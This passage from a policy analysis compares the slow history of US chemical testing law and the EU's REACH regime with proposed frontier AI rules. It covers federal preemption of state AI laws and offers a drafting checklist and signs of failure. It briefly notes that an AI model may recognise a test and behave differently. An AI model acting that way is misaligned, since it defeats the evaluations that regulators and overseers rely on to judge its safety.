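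By 1991 the agency had received test results for only 22 chemicals and had assessed 13 of them, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991). The agency concluded that three of the 13 were dangerous. Results were slow to arrive partly because a testing rule could take three to five years to write, and companies then needed another two or more years to do the tests, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*.

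| Law or programme | Chemicals covered |
|---|---|
| Compulsory American tests, 1976 to about 2006 | Fewer than 200, out of 62,000 in use when reviews began in 1979 |
| Voluntary American programme for chemicals made in large quantities | About 2,800, with no agreement to provide data on more than 200 others |
| Compulsory American tests, 2009 to 2013 | 34 |
| EU registration, by the 2018 deadline | About 21,500 |

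According to GAO, compulsory testing in the United States had reached about 0.3% of the older chemicals by 2006, while the voluntary programme covered at least 14 times as many. A weak legal power can therefore produce less information than a voluntary agreement, though companies decide what the agreement leaves out.

Congress reformed the act in 2016. The EPA can now order tests when it needs the data for a review, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also decide whether each new chemical is safe before a company can sell it, and evaluate older chemicals by fixed deadlines. In January 2021 it ordered tests on nine chemicals at once. But it was short of staff and time, and it finished most of its first ten evaluations late despite its new powers.

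The European Union had already put the burden on companies. Under its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register data on it before selling it. The company can generally go ahead after three weeks if the EU's chemicals agency raises no objection. Registration doesn't mean that the agency has found the chemical safe. Companies can often submit older studies or data on similar chemicals, so there have been fewer new sets of tests than the 21,500 registrations. After finding many registration files incomplete, the EU raised the minimum share that the agency must check from 5% to 20%.

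The American history shows the risk of making access to an AI model depend on evidence that it is dangerous. Executive Order 14409 comes close to this problem because it uses a hacking test to determine which models it covers. A compute threshold avoids the problem because it does not depend on test results. An AI version of the European rule would prohibit release until the developer had filed specified test results, but officials would not have to approve them.

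The comparison with chemicals fails in several ways. Benzene has the same properties today as it had in 1976, so a good test of it stays useful, but a developer can change an AI model within weeks. Toxicologists have agreed on methods for many kinds of test, whereas regulators requiring "data" on an AI model would first have to define what counts. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a chemical can't do. AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because there are only a few dozen frontier releases a year and a government could require tests of all of them instead of choosing among tens of thousands of chemicals.

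### When federal law displaces state law too early

A study or a new testing scheme takes time, but preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can take effect the day a bill becomes law. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have stopped states from enforcing certain rules on developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The text included no delay or end date for this preemption. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of the laws the clause targeted.

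| Federal duty in the July text | When it would start |
|---|---|
| Report on each new model | At once |
| Incident reports | When Commerce sets up a reporting system, due within 180 days |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | After one year |
| Independent verification | One year after Commerce licenses the first available verifier |

If Commerce took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and another six months to license a verifier, the largest developers would have to hire a verifier two years after enactment, and its first report could come six months later. At the recent rate of releases, about 60 frontier models could come out in the meantime. During the first year, a developer could also ignore a safety framework that California law had made binding.

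In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, calls this a "serious hole". He expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that OpenAI's June blueprint has a similar problem. The blueprint would displace state laws while leaving the government to develop tests for loss of control and for AI that speeds up its own development. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

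Supporters of preemption reply that differing state rules cause problems too. King argues that they can duplicate paperwork or contradict each other, which could force a company to make separate products for different states. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". States also have less capacity than the federal government. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that Illinois lacks the expertise and rulemaking power to run a demanding audit system, so developers may hire the auditors who give them the least trouble.

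These are good reasons to want a federal system, but they don't justify removing state rules before that system works. Contradictory rules are also still a mostly hypothetical problem for frontier models, because the transparency duties in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, but judged it probably unnecessary to preempt every kind of state AI law.

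Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces state audit rules and nothing else. Adding a trigger would close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal equivalent was operating, and restoring it if the federal duty lapsed. For audits, "operating" could mean that at least two licensed verifiers had delivered full reports. Companies that wanted a single national rule would then have a reason to help the federal system start quickly.

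An end date alone would not solve the problem. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but on the timetable above there would be no federal verifiers for most of that period. Trahan's latest version avoids much of the danger by leaving stronger state laws in place. The wider dispute continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

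### A drafting checklist

1. State the question the tests and the study must answer, and which findings would tighten, keep or end the duty.
2. Start access and incident reporting at once, without waiting for a pass mark.
3. Give every developer's models a common set of tests, and let testers add new ones.
4. Give the study body a legal right to see the results, with rules for keeping secrets.
5. For each trigger, name the official who decides, the evidence required and a date on which the duty starts anyway.
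6. Let the regulator lower thresholds as well as raise them.
7. Provide money for the testing and for analysing the results.
8. Make the last report due at least six months before a temporary mandate expires, while the legislature is sitting.
9. Say what happens to unfinished tests, stored model weights and release bans if the mandate lapses.
10. Keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement works.

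### Signs of failure after one year and three

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Testing mandate | Testers receive many models late or not at all; the legislature has seen no results; specialist posts are empty | Testers still use the original tests; nobody can name a release, safeguard or rule that changed because of a result; nobody has compared results with later incidents |
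| Study | Members have no draft and no data from developers; the question is still too broad to answer | The government hasn't replied to the recommendations; a trigger finding is still pending; the main proposal is another study |

Officials should be careful how they interpret a record in which every model passes. If a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and developers release 24 models a year, the chance that it flags none of them, even if all are safe, is about 29% in the first year but only about 2.5% over three years. A perfect record after three years therefore suggests that the test is less sensitive than its designers think, or that developers are fixing or holding back models before they submit them. The testers can find out which by asking for the developers' own earlier results.

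A study can succeed even if the legislature rejects its advice. If it answered its question and legislators gave reasons for deciding otherwise, they knew what they were choosing. It is a worse sign if, long after the study is finished, they still cite it as a reason to wait.
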